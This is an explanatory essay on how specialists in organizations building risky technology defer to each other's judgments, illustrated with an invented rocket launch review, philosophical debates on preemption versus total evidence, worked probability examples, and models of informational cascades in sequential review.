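# Deference between specialists in organizations that build risky technology

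## What deferring to a colleague means and why technical organizations depend on it

Organizations that build spacecraft, airliners or frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) divide the work among specialists. No specialist can check all of the others' work, so everyone accepts many conclusions on a colleague's word. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means adopting someone's judgment because they hold it, without having assessed their reasons. Large projects could not run without it, but it is risky because an organization can collect several approvals for work that only one person, or nobody, has examined.

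### An invented launch review

Suppose a rocket is due to fly in two days, and four people must sign a form first. The rocket has a pipe joint with rubber rings that keep propellant from leaking. A sensor sits beside the joint, and the flight software shuts the engine down on the pad if the sensor's reading exceeds a set limit.

| Signer | Can assess directly | Has to take from others |
|---|---|---|
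| Seals engineer | Test records for the rings; whether the test rig resembles the real joint | Whether the software will react to a leak in time; the temperature forecast |
| Software engineer | The code, and simulations of the shutdown | The leak limit, a number from a memo that the seals group wrote two years ago |
| Weather officer | Lightning, wind and air temperature at the pad | What cold or rain does to the rings and the sensor |
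| Launch manager | Schedule, budget, how the parts fit together, each specialist's record | Every technical conclusion above |

All four sign. The seals engineer is slightly worried because the supplier changed the rubber last year and the new rings have been through few tests. But the seals engineer expects the software to catch a leak, so a delay does not seem worthwhile. The software engineer has confirmed that the engine shuts down at the limit, and assumes the limit is right because the seals group chose it. The limit in the code comes from a memo about the old rubber. The seals engineer does not know this, and the software engineer does not know that the rubber changed. If the new rubber tears faster once it starts to leak, the shutdown will come too late.

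Real reviews work in a similar way on a far larger scale. According to Dicht's *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review*, the review for Artemis II, NASA's test flight to take four astronauts around the Moon, brought together engineering teams, mission managers and flight operations leaders. It ended on March 12, 2026 with a "go" and some work still open, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026). A photograph in NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026) shows Lori Glaze, an acting associate administrator, signing the certificate, though no administrator could have redone the analyses behind it.

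### Deference, obedience, politeness and delegation

The software engineer in the example defers to the seals group about the leak limit, believing the number is right because the group believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether a judgment adopted in this way should replace one's own reasons (the preemption view) or count as one piece of evidence among others (the total evidence view). Several other things look much like deference from outside.

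Obedience is doing what one is told while disagreeing. If the software engineer had thought the limit was too high and the manager had said to leave it alone, the engineer might have complied and still thought it was too high. At work, obedience easily turns into deference, because a boss often does know more about what needs doing, and people can come to believe an assumption they first adopted to get on with the job.

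Politeness is also different from deference. The weather officer may doubt the new rings but say nothing because rubber is somebody else's subject and the meeting has run long. The online essay *Dangers of deference* distinguishes believing a person's testimony from adopting a stance without believing it, and from deferring to a belief inferred only from the person's actions. Anyone who concludes from a signature that the signer thinks the launch is safe is inferring a belief from an action.

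Delegation means handing over a task, as when the manager assigns the seals question to the seals engineer. The manager could then check the engineer's answer line by line. Deference means accepting the answer without that check.

### What a signature covers

A domain boundary is the line past which a person can no longer assess a colleague's reasoning directly. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, drew a similar line, based on philosophical argument and observation of scientists at work. A scientist depends opaquely on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part or assess it in depth, and translucently if she has that expertise. Many cases fall between the two, probably including the software engineer's view of the ring tests. Most engineers can see that a graph has only three points, but it takes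 a seals specialist to know whether three are enough for this rubber. A second seals engineer who signed without opening the records would also be deferring, but for lack of time rather than skill. An organization can fix that much more easily, by giving the second engineer an afternoon to read the records.

An internal check is a person or step inside an organization that can both find a danger and stop or change the work. Melody Lovin, a launch weather officer with the 45th Weather Squadron in the United States, told Meteorological Technology International that the officers give the go or no-go decision and can stop a launch if the weather violates their criteria. They are therefore an internal check, with a defined scope. Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs* explains that the forecast probability of a weather violation covers ten lightning rules and constraints such as surface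 winds and temperature, but not upper-level wind shear, solar activity or conditions for recovery. A manager who hears "10 percent" and concludes that there is a 90 percent chance of good weather for every part of the mission is wrongly assuming that the forecast covers those conditions too.

Two checks are independent when one missing a danger does not make the other more likely to miss it. The seals engineer's approval and the automatic shutdown are not independent, even though one is a person's decision and the other a program, because the engineer relies on the shutdown when giving approval and the shutdown uses the seals group's number. *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip's survey of the philosophical literature, cites Alvin Goldman's point that a source that merely repeats another adds no weight to it. The survey also gives Jennifer Lackey's reply that experts hardly ever merely repeat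 a view, because they do some checking before they pass it on. Her reply seems right about scientists in one field, but it is less reassuring about specialists in different fields, who may have no means of checking each other's views. Even partial dependence between checks makes them worth less than the same number of independent ones.

It also matters which judgment people report. A person's own judgment is what they conclude from their own evidence before considering what others think, and their overall judgment is what they conclude afterward. The seals engineer's own judgment was that the new rings needed more tests, but after allowing for the software and everyone else's calm, the engineer's overall judgment was to go. The form has room only for the overall judgment, so the manager never learns of the worry about the rubber. Internet forums have long made this distinction, usually calling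 a person's own judgment an "independent impression". The reference entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that no accepted term existed. Robin Hanson, another participant, fairly objected that evidence can be many steps removed from its source, so it is unclear whether something a person looked up in an encyclopedia belongs to their own impression. The seals engineer, for example, relied on rubber chemistry that others had discovered. For a launch review, it is probably enough to ask what each person thought before hearing from the others.

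Finally, the burden of proof determines whether work stops until someone shows it is safe or continues until someone shows it is unsafe. Suppose nobody has evidence that the new rings leak, or much evidence that they hold. If the launch requires proof of safety, the seals engineer's "I don't know" stops it, but if the engineer has to prove danger, the same answer allows it to go ahead.

### Why refusing all deference is not an option

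If people could sign only for what they had checked themselves, they could sign for very little. The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

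In Hardwig's account, a person B who defers to an expert A has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B may not have done the research, may lack the training or talent to do it, and may be unable to assess A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, he argued, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since each member would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence. People who insisted on independence in everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Checking up on the expert would not make them independent, because they would have to ask other experts and so rely on even more people.

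His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, from an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result called for it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. Some later collaborations have been much larger. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated*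 describes a paper from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations fill 24 of its 33 pages.

In his 1985 paper, Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result, and left the choice to the reader. Either a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, associate the vicarious answer with Hardwig's 1991 paper. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, cites that later paper for the practical premise that gathering and analyzing evidence often takes more time or money than any one scientist has. Miller and Freiman report that Hardwig also argued in the 1991 paper that institutions often fail to punish fraud, so fear of punishment cannot be what makes researchers trustworthy.

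Some philosophers think B does have evidence. Worsnip points out that philosophers now mostly use a wider notion of evidence, on which a reliable person's word is itself evidence for what they say. Critics whom Miller and Freiman discuss add that people usually have indirect evidence too, such as an informant's competence and sincerity, a record of correct predictions, or the same report from several sources. This correction is reasonable but changes the launch manager's position very little, because evidence that the seals engineer is careful is not evidence about what the engineer read this week. Similarly, Miller wrote in earlier work that scientific researchers often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that a colleague who hears such an announcement cannot tell it from one backed by good evidence.

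More recently, Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, grants that scientists must cooperate but denies that they must trust one another. On this account, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely in this sense on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Machery quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior researcher's original data after some exciting early results, and later found that the researcher had made data up. Machery argues that such a scientist need not give up research, but can go on relying on colleagues if there are genuine signs of their competence and intentions. This advice suits a launch review in one respect, since someone who only relies on a report keeps the question open and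 asks again when there is a chance. But at some point the manager has to act on the seals engineer's answer and decide whether to launch.

According to Hardwig, a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, which is especially important in organizations. In the invented review, the chain that starts with the software engineer does not meet this condition because it ends in a memo about a different rubber.

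### Three directions of deference

Deference between specialists is probably the hardest kind to see. It can consist of one specialist copying a single number from a colleague's memo into a program, without a meeting or a separate signature.

Managers defer to specialists more openly, because everyone knows the manager cannot redo the analysis. The manager's job is to combine the specialists' work. Miller and Freiman report that in research across disciplines one leader is typically responsible for this, while the members gradually learn one another's background assumptions and negotiate over them. A launch manager can ask where the leak limit came from without understanding rubber, and is better placed to ask than either engineer.

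Specialists also defer to managers. The weather officer may reason that the manager has heard from every team and would not go ahead if something were seriously wrong. This is partly reasonable, since the manager does see more of the project. How much risk to accept is also a question of values, and knowing about seals gives nobody special authority to answer it. Worsnip makes the same point about epidemiologists, who know how a virus spreads but have no special expertise in weighing infection against the harm of keeping children out of school. But a manager's authority to decide whether to launch does not bring knowledge of whether the seals will hold. Hardwig also allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is giving way to social pressure, and a manager with a launch date to meet has such an interest.

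Deference can become circular when managers and specialists defer to each other. The manager is confident because the specialists signed off, and they signed off partly because the manager seemed confident.

People read a signature as evidence that the signer checked the work, but the signer may have relied on another signature. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem in conversation. People who pass on a judgment without naming its source appear not to be deferring, so a listener who hears it from several of them may count the same evidence several times. The problem also occurs in scientific papers. After misconduct charges against two physicists, one of them Victor Ninov, a commentary in Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the loss of faith* noted that a journal's reviewers cannot know whether the apparatus worked or whether the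 researcher recorded the readings honestly. Ninov had 14 co-authors on the paper in question, and the commentary raised the question of where they had been. An organization that builds something dangerous needs to ask before launch whether the people who signed its forms checked the work themselves.

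## When it is reasonable to adopt another specialist's judgment

On the preemption view, the software engineer in the invented review should set aside any doubts about the joint once the seals group calls it safe, while on the total evidence view the engineer should still give those doubts some weight. Philosophers have argued over the two views since Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

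### The argument for setting one's own reasons aside

Zagzebski took her idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, who held that a legitimate authority's order replaces the reasons a person already had. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing their hurry against the price of a ticket. The driver still knows about both, but neither plays a part in the decision. Zagzebski holds that an expert's belief replaces a layperson's reasons in the same way.

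One argument for deferring completely to an expert is that the expert is more likely to be right than the layperson, and that mixing in the layperson's weaker reasons lowers accuracy. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's reasoning for the second claim. Suppose a layperson forms their own view first, then gives the expert's answer some extra weight wherever the two disagree. They will make mistakes at the expert's rate when the expert's answer prevails, but at their own higher rate when their own answer does. On this argument, they can reach the expert's level only by setting their own reasons aside entirely.

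Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62% of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

Lackey, who rejects the preemption view, replies that people could do as well as the rats without discarding any reasons, so long as the expert's word always outweighed the rest. She also thinks some rules would do better than always agreeing with the expert, such as following the expert unless one knows the expert is wrong. On her total evidence view, everyone should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony along with everything else, as a jury has to when it hears one expert for the prosecution and another for the defense.

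### An expert who is right 90% of the time

Suppose a joint is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone assesses it. The seals engineer, who judges both safe and dangerous joints correctly 90% of the time, says it is safe. The software engineer's rough leak simulation, which is right 60% of the time, indicates danger. The simulation's errors are independent of the seals engineer's.

The seals engineer says "safe" nine times as often about safe joints as about dangerous ones, so the odds that the joint is safe become 9 to 1. The simulation indicates danger for 60% of dangerous joints and 40% of safe ones, or 1.5 times as often, so its warning lowers the odds to 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1. The probability that the joint is safe falls from 90% to about 86%. Over 1,000 such joints, the average results would be as follows.

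| Simulation | Joints | Seals engineer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the seals engineer | 580 | 40 | 7% |
| Disagrees | 420 | 60 | 14% |

Anyone who must answer "safe" or "dangerous" should give the seals engineer's answer in both rows, and to that extent Raz was right. But the seals engineer is wrong twice as often when the simulation disagrees, and people who ignore the simulation lose that warning. *Local Trust*, an essay on the mathematics of deference, describes a similar case in which a forecaster who is better than we are gives a figure of 75%, and our best estimate is 70%.

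Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but not this argument for it. Raz's example was a choice between selling shares and keeping them, but Keren points out that a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the software engineer suspended judgment whenever the simulation disagreed, they would have 40 false beliefs per 1,000 joints instead of 100, but no opinion on 420.

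Still, combining the two sources improves accuracy only slightly. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where zero is perfect. Copying the seals engineer's 90% scores 0.0900, and combining it with the simulation scores 0.0887. If the simulation is no better than a coin toss but the software engineer treats it as 60% reliable, the score is 0.0914, a slightly larger loss than the potential gain. Worsnip describes a similar defense of preemption, in which people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment and so may do better in practice by deferring completely than by weighing the sources incorrectly.

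### What the expert has already taken into account

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited preemption view on other grounds. Laypeople who learn what an expert believes usually also get good reason to think that the expert has evaluated their own evidence better than they have. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares this to seeing widgets that look red and then hearing from a trustworthy colleague that a red lamp is shining on them. The red appearance is then no longer evidence of their color, however vivid it is. Similarly, if the seals engineer had studied the simulation before answering, the 90% would already reflect it, and the software engineer would be counting it twice by lowering the odds to 6 to 1.

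Grundmann sets three conditions for adopting an expert's judgment. There must be no reason to believe that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers. He considers exceptions unusual, and his main example is a pupil learning about Einstein's physics, who has nothing to add. But exceptions are common in organizations, because they divide work so that each specialist knows things the others do not. In the invented review, the seals engineer's approval also rested partly on the shutdown software, which is outside the engineer's field.

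Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, likewise asks why laypeople should assume that the expert has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet via C and D, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually did as the instructor said. The instructor knew the route by heart, but Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor did not know.

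Constantin and Grundmann reply that a question is no longer within the expert's special field when a layperson's method of answering it is as good as the expert's. For example, anyone can look up and see whether a comet has appeared when an astronomer said it would. Jäger objects that astronomers would then lose their authority even when people looked up and saw the comet.

He also argues that experts can offer understanding as well as correct answers. Good teachers want to show pupils which of their reasons were good and where the others went wrong, rather than have them replace those reasons with the teacher's verdict. This is useful in engineering because a software engineer needs to know the reason for the leak limit, not just the number, to realize that a change of rubber matters.

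Bokros defines an authority as someone a person judges to have higher expected accuracy on a particular claim. This definition creates a problem for Lackey's rule of following experts except when one knows better, because anyone who can reliably pick out an expert's mistakes is better placed than the expert on those claims. But people are rarely certain who is better placed, so Bokros recommends averaging the two opinions, with the expert's weighted by the probability that the expert is better placed. If the expert puts safety at 90%, and the software engineer would otherwise put it at 40% but is 95% sure the expert is better placed, the result is 87.5%. Under this method, complete deference is right only for someone who has no doubt about the expert's superiority, so the total evidence view is better in nearly all real cases.

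Averaging suits two people who have looked at the same evidence, but it would be a mistake in the simulation example, where the evidence is separate. A second favorable result should raise confidence. If the simulation had indicated safety, however, averaging would have given 88.5%, which is lower than the seals engineer's own figure. The odds calculation gives 93%.

### When an expert says something outrageous

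Zagzebski's own test case is a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. If the physician's word replaces all the patient's other reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to reject the advice. Zagzebski answers that patients can stop regarding the physician as an authority, since they trust their belief about the pills more than their judgment of the physician. Lackey replies that patients who decide this by comparing the physician's advice with everything else they know are just weighing evidence.

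Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that our only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in our minds. Lackey objects that some people never withdraw their trust, and that a white supremacist's beliefs can easily pass this test if the other beliefs they are checked against came from the same group. Engineers who all learned from one another what a safe O-ring looks like could have a milder form of this problem.

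Grundmann does not accept Zagzebski's answer either, because evidence that no longer counts cannot discredit the expert. He allows laypeople to use only reasons from outside the expert's field, such as what other experts think, plain logic, or knowledge from another discipline. Patients can reject the 4,000 pills because they would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them. By his count, such reasons are enough in six of eight outrageous cases. But he concedes that believing the physician could be rational in a community cut off from all other medical opinion.

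That concession is hard to accept, and Lackey's argument seems stronger. But Grundmann is right that, outside your own field, a claim's seeming absurd is poor evidence that it is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people in the studies Grundmann cites did not switch. Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is stronger against a lone expert than against a broad consensus, since it is hard to imagine most genuine experts agreeing on something obviously absurd. Inside a company, the expert is often a single person, so if a claim sounds absurd, that is a good reason to ask about it.

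### Passing on what you know before deferring

In 2004, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert who can deserve deference. A database expert has more information, while an analyst expert is better at judging what a given piece of information shows. Many specialists are both within their own field, which makes the difference easy to overlook. The seals engineer is better than the software engineer at judging what any fact about rubber means for the joint, but may not have all the facts.

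Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the word "guru" for an adviser who lacks a fact one has but is still the best person to interpret it. He says roughly that one should believe what one expects the guru would believe if given that fact. Suppose the software engineer hears from a supplier that the leak tests used rings from a different production batch. The simulation supported only a weak opinion about the joint, but this is a fact the seals engineer has not seen and might find alarming. If the seals engineer would consider it nine times as likely to turn up with a dangerous joint as with a safe one, the odds that the joint is safe fall from 9 to 1 to even. If the seals engineer would consider it a harmless clerical matter, the odds stay at 9 to 1. The software engineer probably cannot tell how the seals engineer would interpret the fact, and so has little idea what the seals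 engineer would believe.

The obvious solution is for the software engineer to tell the seals engineer the fact and ask again. Colleagues therefore have to share what they know before they defer. Someone who defers while withholding a relevant fact is relying on an answer to a different question, and Grundmann's first condition is not met. Once the seals engineer has considered the fact and answered again, the software engineer can reasonably defer to the new answer and should not subtract anything more for the same fact.

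A specialist who has been told only a conclusion also should not pass it on as an expert judgment. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose competent colleague Nancy reads a patient's scans on Matilda's day off and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda may well know that this is true, but Lackey argues that she should not simply assert it to the patient as an expert, because she could not answer questions about the results or the reasoning. The software engineer who tells a review board that the leak limit is correct is in much the same position. The engineer would help the board more by saying, "The seals group gave us that number two years ago."

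Even an expert who has all the facts may be judging a case unlike the ones behind their track record. If the seals engineer's 90% comes entirely from joints with the old rubber, nobody knows how accurate the engineer is with the new one. If the figure is 70%, the engineer's judgment and the contrary simulation together give odds of 14 to 9 in favor of safety, or about 61%. If the engineer is no better than chance with the new material, only the simulation counts as evidence, and the probability of safety is 40%. A manager should therefore ask which cases the 90% covers before relying on it.

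### Choosing between experts who disagree

When two experts disagree, deference requires choosing between them. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose. All five exist inside a company, though some are much less useful there.

| Goldman's evidence | Inside a company |
|---|---|
| The arguments the two experts give for their views and against each other's | Easy to get, if someone puts both in a room and lets others ask questions |
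| Agreement from other experts | Easy to get, but colleagues often share the same data, training and managers |
| Appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including credentials | Hiring records and peer reviews exist, but a specialist may have no peer on the staff |
| Interests and biases | Staff know about deadlines and bonuses, but these usually affect both experts |
| Track records | Good for frequent, visible outcomes and poor for rare disasters |

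Track records seem the most objective of the five. But Worsnip reports an objection from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that checking whether someone was right before requires an independent way of knowing the truth. A novice often has one when everybody can see the outcome, as when an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Outcomes are little help when failures are rare. An engineer who wrongly approves a joint with a 1-in-100 chance of failing on each flight still has about a 74% chance of seeing 30 flights in a row go well, and of gaining an excellent reputation despite the mistake.

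Arguments are probably the best evidence a company can get quickly. A manager who cannot judge the chemistry can still notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Lackey thinks an adviser's clarity, patience and openness also help in choosing, even when nobody can tell who is more reliable. These qualities make an expert more useful, but they are a risky guide to who is right, since a nervous engineer with three data points can be right when a more fluent colleague is wrong.

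If none of this settles the matter, the manager should not simply go with their own opinion. Worsnip cites Michael Huemer's argument that a question experts cannot agree on must be hard, and that a layperson is even less likely than they are to answer it correctly. Huemer recommends suspending judgment. A launch manager can suspend judgment about the seals, but the rocket will still either launch or not, and the default depends on who carries the burden of proof.

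### Judging outside one's own field

People can also defer too little. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) describes experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack the evidence or skill to do it well. His examples include Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Trespassers are often intelligent and used to being right, and may know too little about the new field to see their own mistakes. Other people can make a similar error by relying on an expert outside the expert's field, as managers did in 2003 when they relied on a tile specialist about damage to a part of the space shuttle Columbia that was not made of tile.

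The simplest advice, to stay within one's field, fails for questions that need evidence or methods from several fields at once, as Ballantyne saw. Whether the rocket can launch safely depends on the rubber, the shutdown software and the weather, so any specialist who answers alone is trespassing on the others' fields. If they all refuse to answer, the decision goes to a manager who knows less about each part than the specialist in it does.

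Specialists can avoid most of the trouble by saying which part of the question they are answering. A seals engineer who says "The rings will hold above this temperature, provided the software shuts the engine down within a second of a leak" stays within their own field and tells the software engineer what to check. Specialists can also ask questions about a colleague's field without trespassing. A weather officer who asks whether anyone has tested the new rubber in rain does not claim to know the answer. A norm against trespassing does harm if it discourages such questions, because someone outside a field may be the only person who has noticed that two fields are using different assumptions.

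### What "safe enough" includes

So far the expert has said only that the joint is "safe". No joint is perfectly safe, so the expert must mean that the danger is below some level they consider acceptable. This acceptable-risk threshold depends on how bad an accident would be compared with a needless delay. If losing the rocket is 999 times as bad as delaying a safe launch, the break-even point is a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Knowing rubber chemistry can help the expert estimate the chance of disaster, but not decide how much worse a disaster would be than a delay.

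Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough based on how serious a mistake would be. He thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

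Rudner argued that experts can't avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities and letting others choose the threshold, because a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence for it is good enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), added that such judgments come up throughout research. She discussed a study of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumors. Classifying a borderline slide risks either raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. An engineer deciding whether a scuffed ring counts as damaged makes the same kind of choice, and it affects any probability the engineer later reports.

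Rudner and Douglas were right that value judgments affect specialists' work before the final decision, but asking specialists for probabilities is still much better than asking only whether something is safe. Two engineers who both put the danger at 10% may disagree about whether to call the joint safe, and a manager who hears only their verdicts will think they disagree about how its rubber rings will perform. A manager who has the figure, and knows how the engineers classified the borderline rings, can see that they disagree about how much risk to take.

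How much the debate over deference matters also depends on the threshold for launching. The chance of danger was 10% without the simulation and 14% with it. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, both are far too high and the launch should not go ahead. Starting from even odds, an expert would have to be right 99.9% of the time for their word alone to bring the danger down to that level. Real reviews usually start from better odds because many tests have already gone well. But close to the threshold, even a weak contrary signal can matter. If an expert who is right 99.9% of the time had brought the danger down to 1 in 1,000, counting a simulation that is right 60% of the time would raise it to about 1 in 667, which is too high to launch.

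## How deference changes what a group can detect

Reviewers will often make fewer mistakes if they defer to a reliable colleague than if they rely on their own findings. But if everyone in a group defers, the group may miss many more dangers, because fewer people look for them and those who find one may not mention it.

### Four signatures and one examination

Suppose four reviewers sign off on a design in turn, and any of them can stop it. Each catches a serious flaw 70% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound designs. If all four examine the design and their mistakes are independent, a flaw gets past everyone about 0.8% of the time (0.3 to the fourth power).

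If the last three reviewers examine the design only half the time, and otherwise trust the approvals already on the form, each of them misses 65% of flaws and the group misses about 8%. If they never examine it, the group misses 30%, the same as a single reviewer, even though four people have signed the form.

| The last three reviewers | Flaws that get past all four | Sound designs stopped |
|---|---|---|
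| Always look | 0.8% | 19% |
| Look half the time | 8% | 12% |
| Never look | 30% | 5% |

Four reviewers with independent vetoes stop nearly a fifth of all sound designs. If one design in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 designs, four examinations catch about 29 more flawed ones than a single examination does, and wrongly stop about 122 more sound ones. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the extra examinations are worthwhile if missing a flaw is more than about four times as bad as stopping a sound design. That is plainly true of a rocket with people on board, especially if a stop means another week of tests rather than cancellation, but probably not of most changes to a company's website.

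Each reviewer has a good reason to defer. Of the same 1,000 designs, the first reviewer approves 885, of which 30 are flawed. A second reviewer who always agrees will be right about 97% of those 885. One who examines them and goes only by the results will catch 21 of the 30 flaws but also reject 43 sound designs, and so will be right about only 94%. Since only 21 of this reviewer's 64 alarms are real, even a reviewer who finds an apparent flaw should conclude that the design is probably sound. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore sign anyway. But a one-in-three chance of a serious flaw is far too high for a launch, and the manager won't learn of that risk if the reviewer signs.

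Another reason to defer is to save effort. Three colleagues who examine a design miss 2.7% of its flaws between them, and a fourth examination would catch another 1.9% of all flaws, so a busy engineer could reasonably skip it. But if all four engineers reason this way, nobody examines the design.

Four reviewers who each independently catch 70% of flaws will together miss about 0.8%. If they share a blind spot, they can miss far more, even if every reviewer always looks. Suppose all four work from the same incomplete test records, one flaw in ten doesn't show up in those records, and each reviewer catches about 78% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 70% of flaws overall, but the group misses about 10%. A fifth reviewer with the same records would hardly help, but one with different records might catch many of the flaws the others can't see.

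### How copying can spread a mistake

People who sign off in turn can also copy a mistake from one another without any of them being careless. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who can see earlier decisions may do best to imitate them instead of using their own information, and that the overall result is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this pattern an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best choice is to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own information. In their example, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to reject it too, and a referee at a third journal has even more.

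Suppose a part is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and reviewers assess it one at a time. Each reviewer runs a test that is right 70% of the time. Reviewers can see the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results.

1. The first reviewer has nothing else to go on, so the verdict matches the test.
2. The second reviewer can infer the first one's test result. If the two results agree, the verdict is the same. If they conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that the second reviewer goes by their own test.
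3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer copies them. Even if the third test points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one.
4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have given the same verdict whatever the test showed, and so learns nothing from it. The fourth is in the third reviewer's position and also copies, as does everyone afterward.
5. If the first two verdicts conflict, they cancel out, and the third reviewer starts again as if first.

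For any such pair, both tests are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and they conflict 42% of the time. Conflicting pairs only postpone the outcome, so the sequence settles on the wrong verdict 9 times out of 58, or about 15.5% of the time. By the tenth reviewer, a cascade has started in about 99% of cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues had people toss a coin when the evidence was balanced, which raises the chance of a wrong verdict to about 25% because the second verdict is then less informative.

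Copying still helps the individual reviewer, who would be wrong 30% of the time alone. But adding reviewers to a cascade doesn't make the group more accurate, whereas if reviewers voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time with nine reviewers and under 2% with 25.

A manager who sees nine approvals in a row can easily overestimate the evidence behind them. If nine independent tests all indicated safety, the chance of danger would be 1 in 2,051. But if the approvals came from a cascade, they reflect only the first two tests, and the chance of danger is about 1 in 6.

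A group can be wrong more often when its best expert speaks first. Suppose the first reviewer's test is right 80% of the time and everyone else's 70%. A second reviewer with a contrary result should still follow the first, so the cascade starts after a single test, and the later reviewers' choices don't reveal their own results. The cascade is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 15.5% when every reviewer's test is right 70% of the time. If the expert speaks third instead, the error rate is about 17%.

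Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a little public evidence can reverse them. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fashions can change so suddenly. In the example, one published test that is 90% accurate and indicates danger would raise the probability of danger from 15.5% to about 62%. But the test has this effect only if people realize they are in a cascade. A manager who treated nine approvals as nine independent tests would put the probability of danger at only 1 in 229 after the same result, and might well dismiss the result as a fluke.

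Reviewers in real organizations can usually talk to one another, so the model understates how much they know about their colleagues' reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, notes that learning from others can pool information efficiently or block learning completely. The outcome depends largely on what people can see. If the reviewers could see earlier test results as well as verdicts, a long enough run of contrary results would overturn a mistaken consensus.

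### Reporting one's own judgment while deferring

People can avoid most of this loss without trusting their colleagues any less. The second reviewer who found an apparent flaw can believe that the design is probably sound and still write, "I found what looks like a crack near the joint." The note gives colleagues evidence that perhaps nobody else has, separate from the reviewer's overall judgment of the design.

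In the cascade example, each reviewer could record their own test result before seeing any verdicts. The ninth reviewer would then have nine results to consider instead of three, counting their own, and would have much better reason to defer to the overall pattern.

Asking reviewers for probabilities also helps. After two "safe" verdicts, a third reviewer would put the probability of safety at 93% if their own test agreed and 70% if it did not. The verdict would be "safe" either way, but a colleague who saw the probability could work out the test result.

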